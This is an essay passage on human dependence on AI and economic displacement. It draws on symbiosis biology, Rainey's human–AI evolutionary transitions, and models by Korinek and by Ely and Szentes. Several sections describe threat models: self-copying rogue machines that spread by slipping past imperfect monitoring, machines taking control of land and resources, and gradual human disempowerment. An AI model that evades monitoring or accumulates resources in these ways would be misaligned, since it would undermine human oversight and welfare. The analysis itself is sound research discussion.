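|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1 | −0.015 | 0 | 100 |
| Help, partial dependence | 1 | 0.005 | 150 | 100 |
| Help, total dependence | −1 | 0.02 | 100 | 0 |

In the first case, the hundred systems lower the growth rate by 1.5, which is more than *r*, so the population shrinks whatever its size. These people do not depend on the systems at all, and would recover to 100 if someone removed the systems in time. If competition were weaker, with *b* at −0.005, the population would survive and settle at 50.

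In the second case, the systems raise the population to 150, and it falls back to 100 without them. Losing the systems would cut the population by a third, so the dependence is serious but partial. In the third case, *r* is negative, so people cannot maintain their population alone. It settles at 100 with the systems and dies out without them. People depend on the systems totally, even though the systems only help them.

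The sign of *b* shows whether the systems help or harm people. The loss from removing them also depends on how well people could manage without them. In this equation, removing the systems can hurt people only if *b* is positive, so a disastrous outage would be evidence against competition.

The numbers are invented to illustrate the distinction and are not estimates for real people or computers. Because *M* is fixed, the equation does not show how people affect the computing systems, so the first case is competition only if people also hold the systems back. If the systems thrived at people's expense, the relationship would be closer to parasitism. The equation also does not specify the resource that the two sides might be short of. In the equation, the ten-thousandth system helps as much as the first, so 10,000 systems would support 5,100 people in the second case. The single number *b*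 combines every good and bad effect of computing, and the equation counts people without regard to their income or influence.

It also treats *r* as constant, so it does not show how dependence develops. Suppose that 100 people with an *r* of 1 adopt computing systems and gradually forget how to live without them, until *r* has fallen to −1 and *b* is 0.02. Their population is still 100, but they would now die out without the systems. If *b* were 0.018, only 80 people would remain, and they would still be totally dependent. So a positive *b* today does not prove that people were right to adopt the systems.

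### How organisms come to need each other

Something like this happened to the cell biologist Kwang Jeon's amoebae. Bacteria spontaneously infected a laboratory strain of *Amoeba proteus*, a large single-celled organism, and at first harmed it. The two later adapted to each other. In *The Large, Free-living Amoebae*, Jeon (1995) describes such microbes as having become necessary components of the cell.

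Lorch and Jeon (1980), in *Resuscitation of amebae deprived of essential symbiotes*, tested this by growing infected amoebae at 26.5 °C, which rid them of their bacteria. The amoebae stopped being viable. Injecting isolated bacteria revived them, so the loss of bacteria, rather than the warmth alone, had made them unviable. After a longer time without bacteria, the amoebae had changed irreversibly and injections no longer revived them. Their nuclei still functioned when the researchers moved them into normal cells, which suggests that the damage was elsewhere in the cell.

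The experiment shows what the amoebae lose without the bacteria, but it can't show that the infection ever benefited them. It also shows that the length of an interruption matters, since a test that restored the bacteria promptly would have made the dependence look much milder.

The parasitic wasp *Asobara tabida*, which lays its eggs in fruit-fly larvae, has a narrower dependence. Its cells contain *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that mothers pass to their offspring in the egg. Dedeine, Vavre and colleagues (2001), in *Removing symbiotic Wolbachia bacteria specifically inhibits oogenesis in a parasitic wasp*, found the bacterium in every wasp they tested from 13 populations. When they removed it with antibiotics, the females produced no mature eggs. The males remained fertile, and both sexes were normal in size and movement. The antibiotic itself probably didn't stop egg production, because the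 same treatment had no such effect on a closely related wasp that has no *Wolbachia*.

The wasp carries three strains of the bacterium. Dedeine, Vavre and colleagues (2004), in *Intra-individual coexistence of a Wolbachia strain required for host oogenesis*, used low doses of antibiotic to breed wasps that had lost one or two strains. The wasps needed only one strain to produce eggs. Females with that strain carried about 250 eggs on average, whichever other strains they had, while all 78 females cured of every strain had no eggs.

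If a male carries one of the other two strains and his mate does not, about 78 per cent of their fertilised eggs, which would have become daughters, die. This gives females that carry the strain an advantage, which helps it spread. The wasp therefore needs one strain to reproduce and carries two others that can kill most of its daughters.

The wasp's ancestors must have made eggs without the bacterium, and Dedeine and colleagues consider how their descendants might have lost the ability. The bacterium might leave a poison in every egg and supply the antidote only to daughters that inherit the bacterium. Or it might once have duplicated some function in egg production, so that the wasp's own gene for that function could decay without harm. Or it might have disturbed the wasp's genes, and the wasp evolved to compensate, so that its genes would now work properly only with the bacterium present.

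The researchers could not decide among these explanations, but they have different consequences. A wasp might evolve resistance to a poison and get rid of the bacterium, but the dependence is probably permanent if the wasp's own genes have changed. *Wolbachia* restores a mutant fruit fly's ability to make eggs, which supports the idea of a decayed gene. *Infectious Speciation Revisited* reports that the bacterium affects programmed cell death during egg production, which is some evidence of how it acts. The dependence also varies within the species. *Influence of Wolbachia on host gene expression in an obligatory symbiosis* reports that wasps cured of the bacterium make no eggs if they come from a French strain, while those from a Canadian strain make a few that abort.

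None of the three explanations requires the bacterium to have made the wasps more fertile. It may have done so when it first spread, but it could also have spread because the mating sabotage favoured the females that carried it. People can also adjust to a disturbance, as the wasp may have done. If a bank closes its branches because most customers use its app, people come to need the app even if it is no better than the branches were.

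### Why losing an ability can pay

Natural selection can also favour dependence directly. In the card game Hearts, players try to avoid taking the queen of spades, which carries as many penalty points as all the other cards combined. *The Black Queen Hypothesis* (Morris, Lenski and Zinser, 2012) compares this card to a task that uses up resources but that some members of a community must perform for the rest to survive. If the benefits leak to neighbours, any organism that stops doing the task saves those resources and still benefits.

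Their main example is *Prochlorococcus*, a very abundant photosynthetic bacterium of the open ocean. Sunlight produces hydrogen peroxide in seawater, and within hours enough can build up to kill a pure culture of the bacterium. Most of its close relatives make an iron-rich enzyme that breaks the peroxide down, but *Prochlorococcus* has lost the gene for it. It survives because other microbes destroy the peroxide that seeps into their cells, which also lowers the amount in the water around them.

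Morris and colleagues measure the benefit of losing a gene as the proportion of a scarce nutrient that it saves,

$$B = \frac{Q_A - Q_M}{Q_A},$$

where *Q*ₐ is the amount that an ancestral cell needs and *Q*ₘ the amount that a cell without the gene needs. Dropping the enzyme saves about 0.2 per cent of the cell's iron. That is a tiny gain, but if iron limits growth and cells divide once a day, the descendants of one such mutant would make up 99 per cent of the world's *Prochlorococcus* in less than 125 years.

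The cost depends on the neighbours. Let *k*ₘ be the rate of peroxide removal at which the mutant grows at full speed, and *k* the rate it actually gets. If the mutant would not grow at all without help, and growth rises steadily with *k*, the cost is

$$C = \frac{k_M - k}{k_M}.$$

Losing the gene is an advantage as long as *B* is greater than *C*. With *B* at 0.002, the neighbours must provide more than 99.8 per cent of the protection that the mutant needs. When they do, a gain of one part in five hundred is enough to make a species totally dependent on them. The process stops if the neighbours that provide protection become too rare, because losing the gene would then do more harm than good, so some organisms always keep the ability.

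Depending on others helps an organism only when they supply plenty of what it needs, and often they don't. In *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* (2026), researchers watched single cells of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that had lost the ability to make an amino acid. These cells grew poorly beside normal ones, which leaked too little of the amino acid, and grew even worse in clusters, where they used up what little there was. They outgrew normal cells only if the researchers added amino acids or the leakage exceeded a threshold.

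In the Black Queen hypothesis, competition occurs mainly among the organisms that become dependent. *Prochlorococcus* displaced its ancestors, which needed more of the same iron. Morris and colleagues point out that dependent organisms harm their helpers only if the same resource limits both. Many of the helpers of *Prochlorococcus* feed on carbon it captures from the sea, so they may even have benefited when it grew faster. The competition among people that Butler's fictional author described could likewise make them dependent on computing without any rivalry between people and computers.

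A species can help another while also competing with it. *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* (2025) reports that other drifting photosynthetic organisms that compete with *Prochlorococcus* also protect it from peroxide. In the growth equation, *b* would be the sum of the two effects. If *b* were positive, the rivals would be doing more good than harm, but they could still be competing with *Prochlorococcus*. The same could be true of a data centre that helps a town's hospital but raises the town's electricity bills.

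Morris and colleagues also suggest that a helper may accumulate tasks. If a cell needs 100 units of iron and drops a task that uses 10, it saves 10 per cent. Dropping a second task of the same size saves 10 of the remaining 90, or 11 per cent, so each loss makes the next more rewarding. The helpers might end up few but secure, because the other organisms need them. This resembles Hendrycks's point that people hesitate to switch off a system they rely on, although in the ocean the dependent organisms are the common ones. In some surface waters, *Prochlorococcus* and one other group that lacks the enzyme account for half or more of all microbes.

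The comparison with computing has one large flaw because Black Queen helpers have no bargaining power over the neighbours that depend on them. *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* emphasises that these helpers are passive and benefit their neighbours inadvertently. A microbe that cleans the water around *Prochlorococcus* cannot demand anything in return or threaten to stop. Dependence on a company that sells computing does give its owners bargaining power, because the company can raise its price or cut a customer off.

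### When two organisms become one

Dependence between organisms can be a step towards their merging. Some biologists think the ancestors of complex cells lived in mats of microbes that had come to rely on each other's products. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* describes the Black Queen process as one proposed source of that reliance. Eventually one microbe came to live permanently inside another and became the mitochondrion, which supplies most of the cell's energy.

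This was a transition in individuality, in which organisms that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces and undergoes selection as a whole. The parts may be relatives, like the cells of an animal, or unrelated partners, like the two microbes. Gillings, Kemp and Hilbert suggest that people and the digital world might merge, which would be a transition between unrelated partners.

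In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) works out how such a merger might begin. Selection cannot act on a new kind of unit until the unit can reproduce, but reproduction is so complicated that it would normally have to evolve by selection. Rainey proposes that the surroundings can supply it at first. In a pond, for example, microbes form a mat around each reed. When one mat collapses, cells from another drift over and start a new mat that resembles the one they came from. The spacing of the reeds has, in effect, allowed the mats to reproduce. Rainey calls this ecological scaffolding.

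He also reports an experiment with two strains of a bacterium that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Researchers grew mixtures of the two in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the mixtures and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose which mixtures to keep at random, the green strain, which grows faster, had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the mixtures closest to an even balance, which look yellow, both strains survived, because selection among the mixtures overcame the green strain's advantage within each one. The strains did not come to depend on each other during the experiment, so Rainey relies on mathematical models for that step.

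For people, the scaffold could be a law requiring everyone to own an AI device and parents to copy the contents of theirs to a new device for each child. Families would then differ in their AI as well as their genes, children would inherit both, and selection could act on person and device together. Rainey notes that people already pass on old phones with the apps still installed. He concedes that people would not fully depend on their devices at first, but he expects continued selection to make them do so quickly. Shared inheritance would therefore come before total dependence, whereas the warnings about growing reliance suggest the opposite order.

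Rainey calls the change "imminently realizable". A government could perhaps pass the law soon, but selection would take much longer. The bacteria went through 35 rounds in 70 days, and the researchers discarded half of the mixtures in every round. Thirty-five human generations, at 25 to 30 years each, would take 875 to 1,050 years. A comparable effect in people would also require some families to have many more surviving children than others because of the AI they had inherited.

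Rainey says that people and their gut microbes would evolve as units if babies got their microbes only from their mothers and no others moved in afterwards. An AI device breaks the second condition whenever it downloads an update. If a company sends the same new model to every household, the update removes much of the difference between families that selection would have to act on.

He also worries about who would control what parents pass on, since a state or a religious group could add content that served its own interests. He thinks a child should perhaps get its AI from only one parent, as it normally does its mitochondria. If mitochondria came from both parents, rival lineages could spread inside the child at its expense. So even a completed merger needs some way to prevent conflict among its parts.

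### What a human–AI individual would need

Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg made a broader version of the case in PNAS in September 2025. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary, *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), AI already influences people's choices of partner, career and education, people and AI shape each other through feedback, and people increasingly rely on AI for memory and decisions. In a future union, people might provide reproduction and energy while AI handled the information. Rainey and Hochberg write that AI might become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual" (quoted in the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*, 2025).

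A merger would probably involve these signs of influence and dependence, but we would also expect them if people and AI stayed separate. People with type 1 diabetes depend totally on insulin and organise their days around it, yet they do not form a new individual with the factory that makes it.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) uses "autogenic" to describe a component that arises within a lineage, as AI arose among people, in contrast to a partner that arrives from outside. Most such components stay part of the organism that produced them, like an extra copy of a gene. Some escape, such as the few cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that spread from one animal to another and have evolved on their own for many generations. A third possibility is that the component becomes part of how the lineage reproduces, and a new individual arises only in that case.

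Rainey considers three routes for AI. In the first, AI systems persist and influence which people have children, but do not reproduce. He thinks that current language models broadly fit this description, and that this route does not produce a new individual without further changes. In the second, AI systems copy themselves, evolve independently and then form partnerships with people. In the third, which he considers the clearest candidate, children inherit AI from their parents. In the second and third routes, the combination of person and AI would itself have to reproduce.

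In effect, a person and an AI system would have to meet Lewontin's conditions as a pair, which they now do only in part.

- Pairs of people and AI systems must differ from one another. They do to some extent, because an assistant with a memory accumulates a different history with each user, although millions of users may share one underlying model.
- The differences must affect how many children people have. This is plausible if AI influences whom they marry.
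- Each pair must reproduce as a pair. At present it does not. A couple's new baby does not arrive with a copy of their AI systems, and companies release new models regardless of whether their users have children.
- The child's pairing must resemble the parents'. Old phones and family subscriptions produce a faint resemblance, but no reliable inheritance.

The third and fourth requirements are the main obstacles, and greater dependence would not remove them. People could become unable to live without AI and still reproduce in the ordinary way, while the AI came from a factory or data centre. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey does not predict a transition and only sets out how to recognise one.

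Biologists also disagree about whether people are candidates for any such change. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) call the field "still largely speculative" in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, their introduction to a collection that includes Rainey's paper. The collection ends with a contribution from the biologist Daniel McShea, who doubts that a human transition has happened, is under way or will happen soon.

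People also sometimes speak of merging with AI to mean that a person and a computer think as one. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, separates this from the evolutionary question and describes five levels of integration, from occasional use of a tool to a shared memory that both sides maintain and revise. The second level, in which AI organises information while people keep their own goals and judgement, is common today, but the fifth has not been established. A navigation app can become indispensable without going beyond the second level, so dependence is poor evidence of a merger in this sense too.

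Rainey's argument might play out fastest among companies, which vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a company stored its routines, training and ways of making decisions in an AI system, somebody could copy the system to a new site, hire new people and obtain a second company much like the first. Competition could then favour the combinations of business and AI that copied themselves best. Franchises already copy businesses using operating manuals, but a manual cannot supervise staff. Rainey expects such companies to select, train and keep people who comply with the AI's routines. People who did not comply could lose their jobs, but selection among companies would not require them to die or have fewer children.

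He bases his warning on the mitochondrion. One of the two original microbes gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. He argues that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that begins a merger will end up controlling it, so people could become an essential but subordinate part of something they created.

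Hochberg finds such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since earlier transitions also reduced the autonomy of the parts and produced more complex and stable organisms. But stability benefits the whole organism, and people might reasonably object to being one of its parts. Mitochondria are well supplied and constantly copied in nearly every cell of the human body, so they have not lost a competition with the rest of the cell, but they can no longer live anywhere else. People in a comparable position might be numerous and well fed but have little say over how they lived. In the growth equation, this would appear as help, because *H* is the number of people and does not reflect who makes the decisions.

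## Economic models of people and machines sharing scarce resources

Economic models can include a scarce resource and an effect that changes as the systems multiply, both of which the growth equation left out. Economists also have an older reason to doubt Butler's conclusion. Two parties can usually gain by trading, even when one is better at everything.

### Comparative advantage and its limit

Suppose that in an hour a machine can bake 60 loaves or mend six coats, while Anna can bake two loaves or mend one coat. The machine is better at both jobs, but it bakes ten fewer loaves for each coat it mends, while Anna bakes only two fewer. Economists say she has a comparative advantage in mending. If the machine's owner gives her five loaves for each coat she mends, she earns five loaves an hour instead of two, and he gives up five loaves per coat instead of ten.

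Anna's good wage depends on machines being scarce. Suppose that anyone can hire as many as they like for three loaves an hour. A machine mends six coats in that time, so nobody will pay Anna more than half a loaf for mending one. Baking for an employer would earn her only a tenth of a loaf an hour. Mending is still her comparative advantage and she can still find work, but she earns only four loaves in an eight-hour day, so her family will go hungry if it needs six.

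A worker who owned an oven and a wheat field would be safe, because she could ignore the machines and bake for herself. The usual guarantee that nobody loses by trading depends on being able to refuse to trade, and a worker who owns only her labour does not have that option.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, describe thinking as the last area in which people have a comparative advantage over machines. They expect human labour to become redundant if AI can match people's general intelligence, though they add that "we are clearly not there yet". Strictly speaking, people would still have a comparative advantage in something, since it depends only on relative productivity across tasks, but their wages could fall below what they need to live on.

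### What happened to the horses

Working horses are the standard example. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses*. Railways had replaced the stagecoach by then, but growing cities needed horses to pull cabs and omnibuses. Cars and tractors then replaced most of them, and by 1960 the country had only three million horses. These counts imply a fall of about 86 per cent, but the article gives nearly 88, which would fit a starting figure of about 25 million. The number may well have kept rising after 1900, since Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) tentatively places the peak in the 1910s.

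Horses could still do useful work after that, but their numbers declined because "at the margin the horse was not worth its feed and care", as Equitable Growth explains.

The Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief made the comparison between horses and workers famous. *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (Leontief, 1983) predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor in production, as horses had on farms. In a passage that the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints, Leontief says that a machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable* (Leontief, 1979) had already used horses to criticise the usual measure of labour productivity, output per worker, which can be high even when workers' jobs are not secure. If tractors replace horses and the harvest stays the same, the harvest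 per horse rises every year until the last horse leaves the farm.

Accepting lower pay gives workers limited protection against being replaced by machines. *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016) points out that smaller oat rations might have delayed the replacement of horses but would not have prevented it. Workers also need enough pay to live on, and the cost of a machine may keep falling below that amount.

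However, tractors burned fuel, while horses ate oats and hay, so the two did not compete for food. Horse numbers fell because owners stopped breeding animals that cost more to keep than they earned. In Boudry and Friederich's terms, horses were domesticated, and their numbers depended on their usefulness to their owners. A fall in demand for human labour, by contrast, would first threaten people's incomes and affect their numbers only indirectly.

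Brynjolfsson and McAfee note that individuals own all the non-governmental wealth in capitalist societies, directly or through funds, so they could share the returns on machines even if wages fell. But this wealth is very unevenly distributed. They quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a population generally owns little more than 5 per cent of it. Most people would therefore receive little of the returns unless others shared with them.

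People can vote for a share of the income from machines, and can revolt if voting fails. Leontief joked that if the horses replaced by machines had been able to join the Republican or Democratic Party, they might have got the money they needed from Congress. Brynjolfsson and McAfee give the example of Alaska, where voters agreed by two to one to put part of the state's oil revenue into a fund, which paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014. They also expect people to keep wanting human coaches, teachers and bartenders, which would preserve some jobs, though it is hard to know how many people could make a living from them.

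### Korinek's absorption frontier

The horse comparison leaves out the possibility of machines taking resources that people need. Korinek (2018) focuses on that possibility in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*. He imagines an observer from another galaxy who watches people and machines interact and cannot tell which is in charge. In his account, both absorb part of the economy's output to maintain themselves and increase their numbers, and both supply work. As he told the Darden School of Business, people eat food and machines absorb electricity, "but the basic economic function is the same". Ordinary economics, by contrast, treats people as agents who consume and machines as objects in which people invest.

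People and machines also share a fixed factor, *T*, such as land or energy, which no amount of work can increase. Korinek's absorption frontier is the set of all combinations of human and machine numbers that the economy can sustain indefinitely. In a simple version, *H* people and *M* machines each need one unit of output, and each machine does the work of *A* people. The frontier is then

$$H + M = \sqrt{T\,(H + AM)}.$$

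The left side is what everyone needs, and the right side is what they produce together. The square root means that each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before, so four times as many workers produce only twice as much.

Let *T* be 100. This number and the values of *A* below are invented for illustration, not taken from Korinek. Without machines, the land supports 100 people, who produce 100 units. If each machine does half a person's work, so that *A* is 0.5, adding 20 machines cuts the number of people to about 69, because the machines use more than they add to output and leave less for people.

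If each machine does the work of five people, the result depends on how many machines there are.

| Machines | People | Wage per person | Earnings per machine | Land rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.50 | – | 50 |
| 20 | 132 | 0.33 | 1.64 | 76 |
| 100 | 156 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 128 |
| 300 | 100 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 200 |
| 500 | 0 | – | 0.50 | 250 |

The first machines increase the population a great deal, to a peak of about 156 people at 94 machines. After that, each extra machine crowds people out. At 300 machines the population is back to what it was without any machines, and at 500 it is zero. The counterpart of *b* in the growth equation therefore starts positive and turns negative, although the machines themselves have not changed.

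Wages explain the turning point. In a competitive market, workers earn what one more worker like them would add to output, and landowners get the rest. The hundredth person adds only half a unit, so the first machine adds half of *A* and earns more than the one unit it uses only if *A* is more than 2. A machine that does the work of one and a half people would still reduce the number of people the land can support. If *A* is 5, each machine earns more than it uses until there are 94 machines, and less after that.

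In the model, a machine that does not pay for itself survives by receiving part of the land rent. At the human peak, people own all the land, and its rent provides four-fifths of their income. Supporting 300 machines takes 112.5 of the 200 units of rent, and supporting 500 takes all of it. So in this example, machines crowd people out only as they, or whoever runs them for some purpose other than feeding people, gain control of the land.

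Korinek suggests several ways this might happen. Machines might start with some property, save more patiently than people do, outwit people, or use force. He cites computer viruses as machines that absorb resources outside the market without needing consciousness. He also rejects the common argument that an economy needs people to buy its products, since in the example 500 machines produce 500 units and use them all.

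Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, concludes that if machines keep becoming more productive, human wages and numbers both fall towards zero, with three exceptions. People survive if they keep all property rights and machines have none. In the worked example of this case, the human population keeps growing while wages shrink towards zero, and people live almost entirely on rent. People also survive if machines have no use for the scarce inputs that people's goods require, or if machines need something that only human labour can supply, which would give people much the same security as Butler's bumblebee.

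The example assumes that people have more children whenever they can feed them. That was roughly true for much of history, but many rich societies now have small families. If people kept their number at 100 and added 105 machines, each person could have 1.45 units instead of 1. A modern society seems more likely to use the gain this way, to make people richer rather than more numerous.

The equation's assumption of a fixed factor is also uncertain. Land is close to fixed, but the energy supply can grow for a long time. Korinek sees possible early signs of the competition in the rising pay of programmers, the price of land in Silicon Valley and the falling share of income that goes to workers. These facts fit his model but have other explanations. For instance, building restrictions can make houses expensive wherever good jobs attract people. Data on electricity and employment would be a more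 direct test.

### Machines that favour their own copies

In Korinek's model, landowners are safe as long as they keep their land. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which people own all the electricity and firms but still end up with nothing.

In one model, machines use electricity to make new machines or goods for people. The total supply of electricity is fixed. People decide how much each machine gets and can unplug it, but its software determines how much of each product it makes. The machine first makes a certain number of copies of itself, including the software, and then makes goods. Machines last for one round of production, so in a stable economy each makes exactly one copy.

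Suppose a machine makes ten units a round, one copy of itself and nine goods. A software error then creates a machine that makes two copies and eight goods. If nobody can tell it apart from the others, it has 1,024 descendants after ten rounds, while an ordinary machine has one. This meets all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

If buyers can read the software perfectly, the market can stop the rogue machines from spreading. Buyers can value them at zero, so a firm that runs one wastes electricity on copies it cannot sell. The firm then gives the machine less power. Ely and Szentes prove that prices like these can keep the efficient economy stable. But understanding the software is not enough by itself, because if every kind of machine sold at the same price, firms would have no reason to cut off the rogue ones, which could spread even though buyers could identify them.

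If buyers cannot read the software at all, the efficient economy is unstable. In the only stable outcome, machines make only machines and people consume nothing. Each machine gets just enough electricity to replace itself, so no line of machines can outgrow the others. The price of electricity is zero, so owning it is worthless.

The surprising case is the one in between. Buyers see roughly how many copies the producing machine made, with a random error of at most *a* in either direction. They can identify a rogue machine only when the reading is too high for an ordinary one. If a rogue makes *h* copies, slightly more than one, its line grows each round by a factor of at least

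$$h\,G(1+a-h),$$

where *G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is no more than *x*. This is a lower bound because it assumes that buyers destroy all the copies whenever they identify a rogue.

Suppose that *a* is 0.1 and small errors are more likely than large ones, with the probability falling steadily to zero at the limits. A rogue that makes 1.05 copies on average gets caught 12.5 per cent of the time. Its growth factor could then be as low as 0.92, so buyers can eliminate it. One that makes 1.01 copies gets caught only 0.5 per cent of the time, so it grows by a factor of at least 1.005 and spreads. When the excess is small, halving it halves the advantage but cuts the chance of detection to a quarter. A rogue with a small enough excess can therefore always spread unless the readings are perfect. Ely and Szentes conclude that the only stable outcome is again zero consumption.

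The result gives no timescale. In the example, if prices did not change, rogues making 1.01 copies would need between about 700 and 1,400 rounds to grow from one machine in a thousand to half of them. That could take days for software that copies itself every few minutes, and thousands of years for factories that last a decade. Better monitoring slows the spread. If the errors were ten times smaller, the largest advantage the formula guarantees to a rogue would be about a hundred times smaller.

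The conclusion does not hold for every kind of imperfect monitoring, because it also depends on how the errors are distributed. Ely and Szentes assume that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero at the limits. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely instead, the rogue making 1.01 copies would get caught 5 per cent of the time. If buyers scrapped every machine with an impossible reading, the rogue's growth factor would be only 0.96, and precise monitoring could keep the efficient economy stable.

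A buyer in the model also judges each machine from a single reading, which makes a one per cent excess hard to see. With the first kind of error, the excess would start to show in the average of about 70 machines from the same line. The lineage records that Rana and Singh propose would make such averages possible, although a long series of tiny changes might still be hard to trace.

Ely and Szentes's model helps people by assuming that machines never resist being unplugged. But it puts people at a disadvantage by assuming that nobody can rewrite the software, that firms do not change how they buy machines even as goods for people disappear, and that electricity has no use outside the machines. The owners of electricity therefore supply all of it even when the price is zero. If families could heat their homes with that electricity, they would not give it away, and machines that made only unsaleable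 machines would bring in no money to buy it. The zero-consumption outcome could not then last in the form the model describes, though the efficient economy might still be unstable.

The assumption furthest from current practice is that a machine installs its own code on whatever it builds. People now decide which software goes onto new hardware. Ely and Szentes cite AI being used to train AI as a looser present-day example, but there too a developer chooses what to keep. The model still shows one way the foresight that Boudry and Friederich rely on could fail. In it, no buyer wants a rogue machine, but rogues spread because they are too similar to good ones. This is a reason to take such a failure seriously, though not evidence that it is happening.

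The machines in this model compete with other machines for a share of production. They do not compete directly with people, as Ely and Szentes point out when contrasting their work with Hendrycks's. People lose out because production stops serving them, and they would die if they had no other source of food.

### Wages when machines can do every task

In Korinek's model of land, a machine is equivalent to a certain number of workers, but real machines take over some tasks long before others. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) therefore divides work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. The tasks depend on one another. Delivering a parcel, for example, requires both planning the route and carrying the box upstairs. Machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, and that level rises over time. In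 the paper, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means that machines can do all the tasks.

Automation at first raises wages in this model, because it makes the automated tasks cheap and the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck. Suppose there are ten units of capital, meaning machines and equipment, for each unit of labour. When machines do half the tasks, each automated task has ten times as much capital as each human task has labour, so labour is scarce and earns more. When machines do ten-elevenths of the tasks, the two amounts are equal, and a unit of labour is worth no more than a unit of capital. Wages start to fall before that point, and they fall steeply. In Korinek and Suh's illustration, they drop by about 85 per cent once machines can do roughly 83 per cent of the tasks.

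Saving has the opposite effect, because it adds capital and makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. In a simulation where the share of tasks left to people shrinks by one per cent a year, output grows at about 2 per cent and wages rise with it indefinitely. If machines become able to do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but some tasks remain very hard to automate, and wages begin to recover around the ninth year as capital builds up.

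With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the wage collapses under full automation from about 1.4 units to 0.5, rather than to zero. The model does not include a minimum that a person needs to live, so it cannot show whether 0.5 is enough.

The outlook for workers worsens when Korinek and Suh add a factor in fixed supply, such as minerals or matter, that receives a tenth of output. Saving then becomes less and less rewarding, so capital eventually stops keeping up with automation. Even in the gradual scenario, where wages rose for ever without the fixed factor, they now peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce. Wages fall to the return on capital, which would be 0.14 with the same discount and depreciation rates. The result requires automation to keep approaching 100 per cent, but not to reach it.

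The economy can still get much richer. In the full-automation scenarios without a fixed factor, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year. The model has a single representative household that supplies the labour and owns all the capital, so it becomes very rich even though its wage collapses. Most real households own little capital, so their experience would probably be closer to Anna's.

Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep growing even when machines could do every job, if society reserves enough work for humans, such as that of priests and judges. Slowing automation can also help workers, though the economy gives up a growing share of its potential output. If AI speeds up research as well as production, it can raise the returns to every factor of production, including labour.

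### What ownership changes

On Korinek's frontier, how many people can survive depends on which people own the scarce factor, land. At the point with the most people, 156 people live with 94 machines, each person's wage is 0.2 units, and the land yields 125 units of rent. If the people own equal shares of the land, they can all live. If ten of them own all of it, those ten receive 12.5 units of rent each, while the other 146 earn a fifth of what they need. The machines own nothing in either case. The 146 would die or have no children because the landowners kept the rent.

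Korinek suggests that one could already think of large technology companies as artificially intelligent agents, since they absorb resources to maintain and improve themselves while their shareholders have little control. He also considers rich people who use technology to enhance their bodies and minds until they differ greatly from everyone else. In that case, as in Butler's essay on machines as extra limbs, people compete with each other, and only one side can afford the machines.

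Korinek's policy options follow from the scarcity of the fixed factor. A government could pay everyone enough to live on and adjust the amount regularly. It could steer research towards technology that helps people without replacing them. Or it could create a human "reservation" by giving people property rights with restrictions. If those rights covered land and energy but had no restrictions, a person short of money might sell their share to a company that runs machines, and the land would then support machines instead of people. A ban on such sales would prevent this, but it would also stop people from selling for good reasons, such as moving to another country.

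A tax on land rent could fund these payments without reducing the amount of land, whereas a tax on wages may discourage work. In the example, the government would need to redistribute almost all the rent to keep 156 people alive, since they and the machines together need everything the economy produces. With 100 people, it could give everyone the unit they need and have 45 units left over. Redistribution is therefore much easier if people use the gains from technology to live better rather than to have more children.

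The economist Patrick Francois argues in *Comment* that if labour becomes largely redundant, the health of a society will depend on whether those who own the key inputs share their returns with those who own only their labour. Alaska's voters could claim a share of the oil revenue because the state already had it and their votes counted. People whose work nobody needs would have to keep that kind of political power without the leverage of withholding their labour, and those who warn of gradual disempowerment doubt that they could.

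## Whether people lose influence when they are no longer needed

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for that doubt in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose nearly all their influence over the economy, culture and the state without anyone planning it or any AI system turning against them. It would be enough for companies, governments and individuals to keep handing work to AI whenever it does the work better or more cheaply than a person. Hendrycks's argument requires AI systems to become selfish, but this one applies even if every system does exactly what its owner asks.

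Institutions serve people partly because people control them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible cause matters more. Economies, armies and governments have always needed people to run them, so those that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. If AI removes the need for people, Kulveit and colleagues expect the deliberate controls to weaken too.

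### What institutions have needed from people

People influence the economy as workers and as customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output, and pay for labour has accounted for about 60 per cent of output for more than a century. A café serves coffee its customers like because they have money to spend, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If AI takes over that work, a smaller share of the money goes to those customers, and they have less influence over what the café sells.

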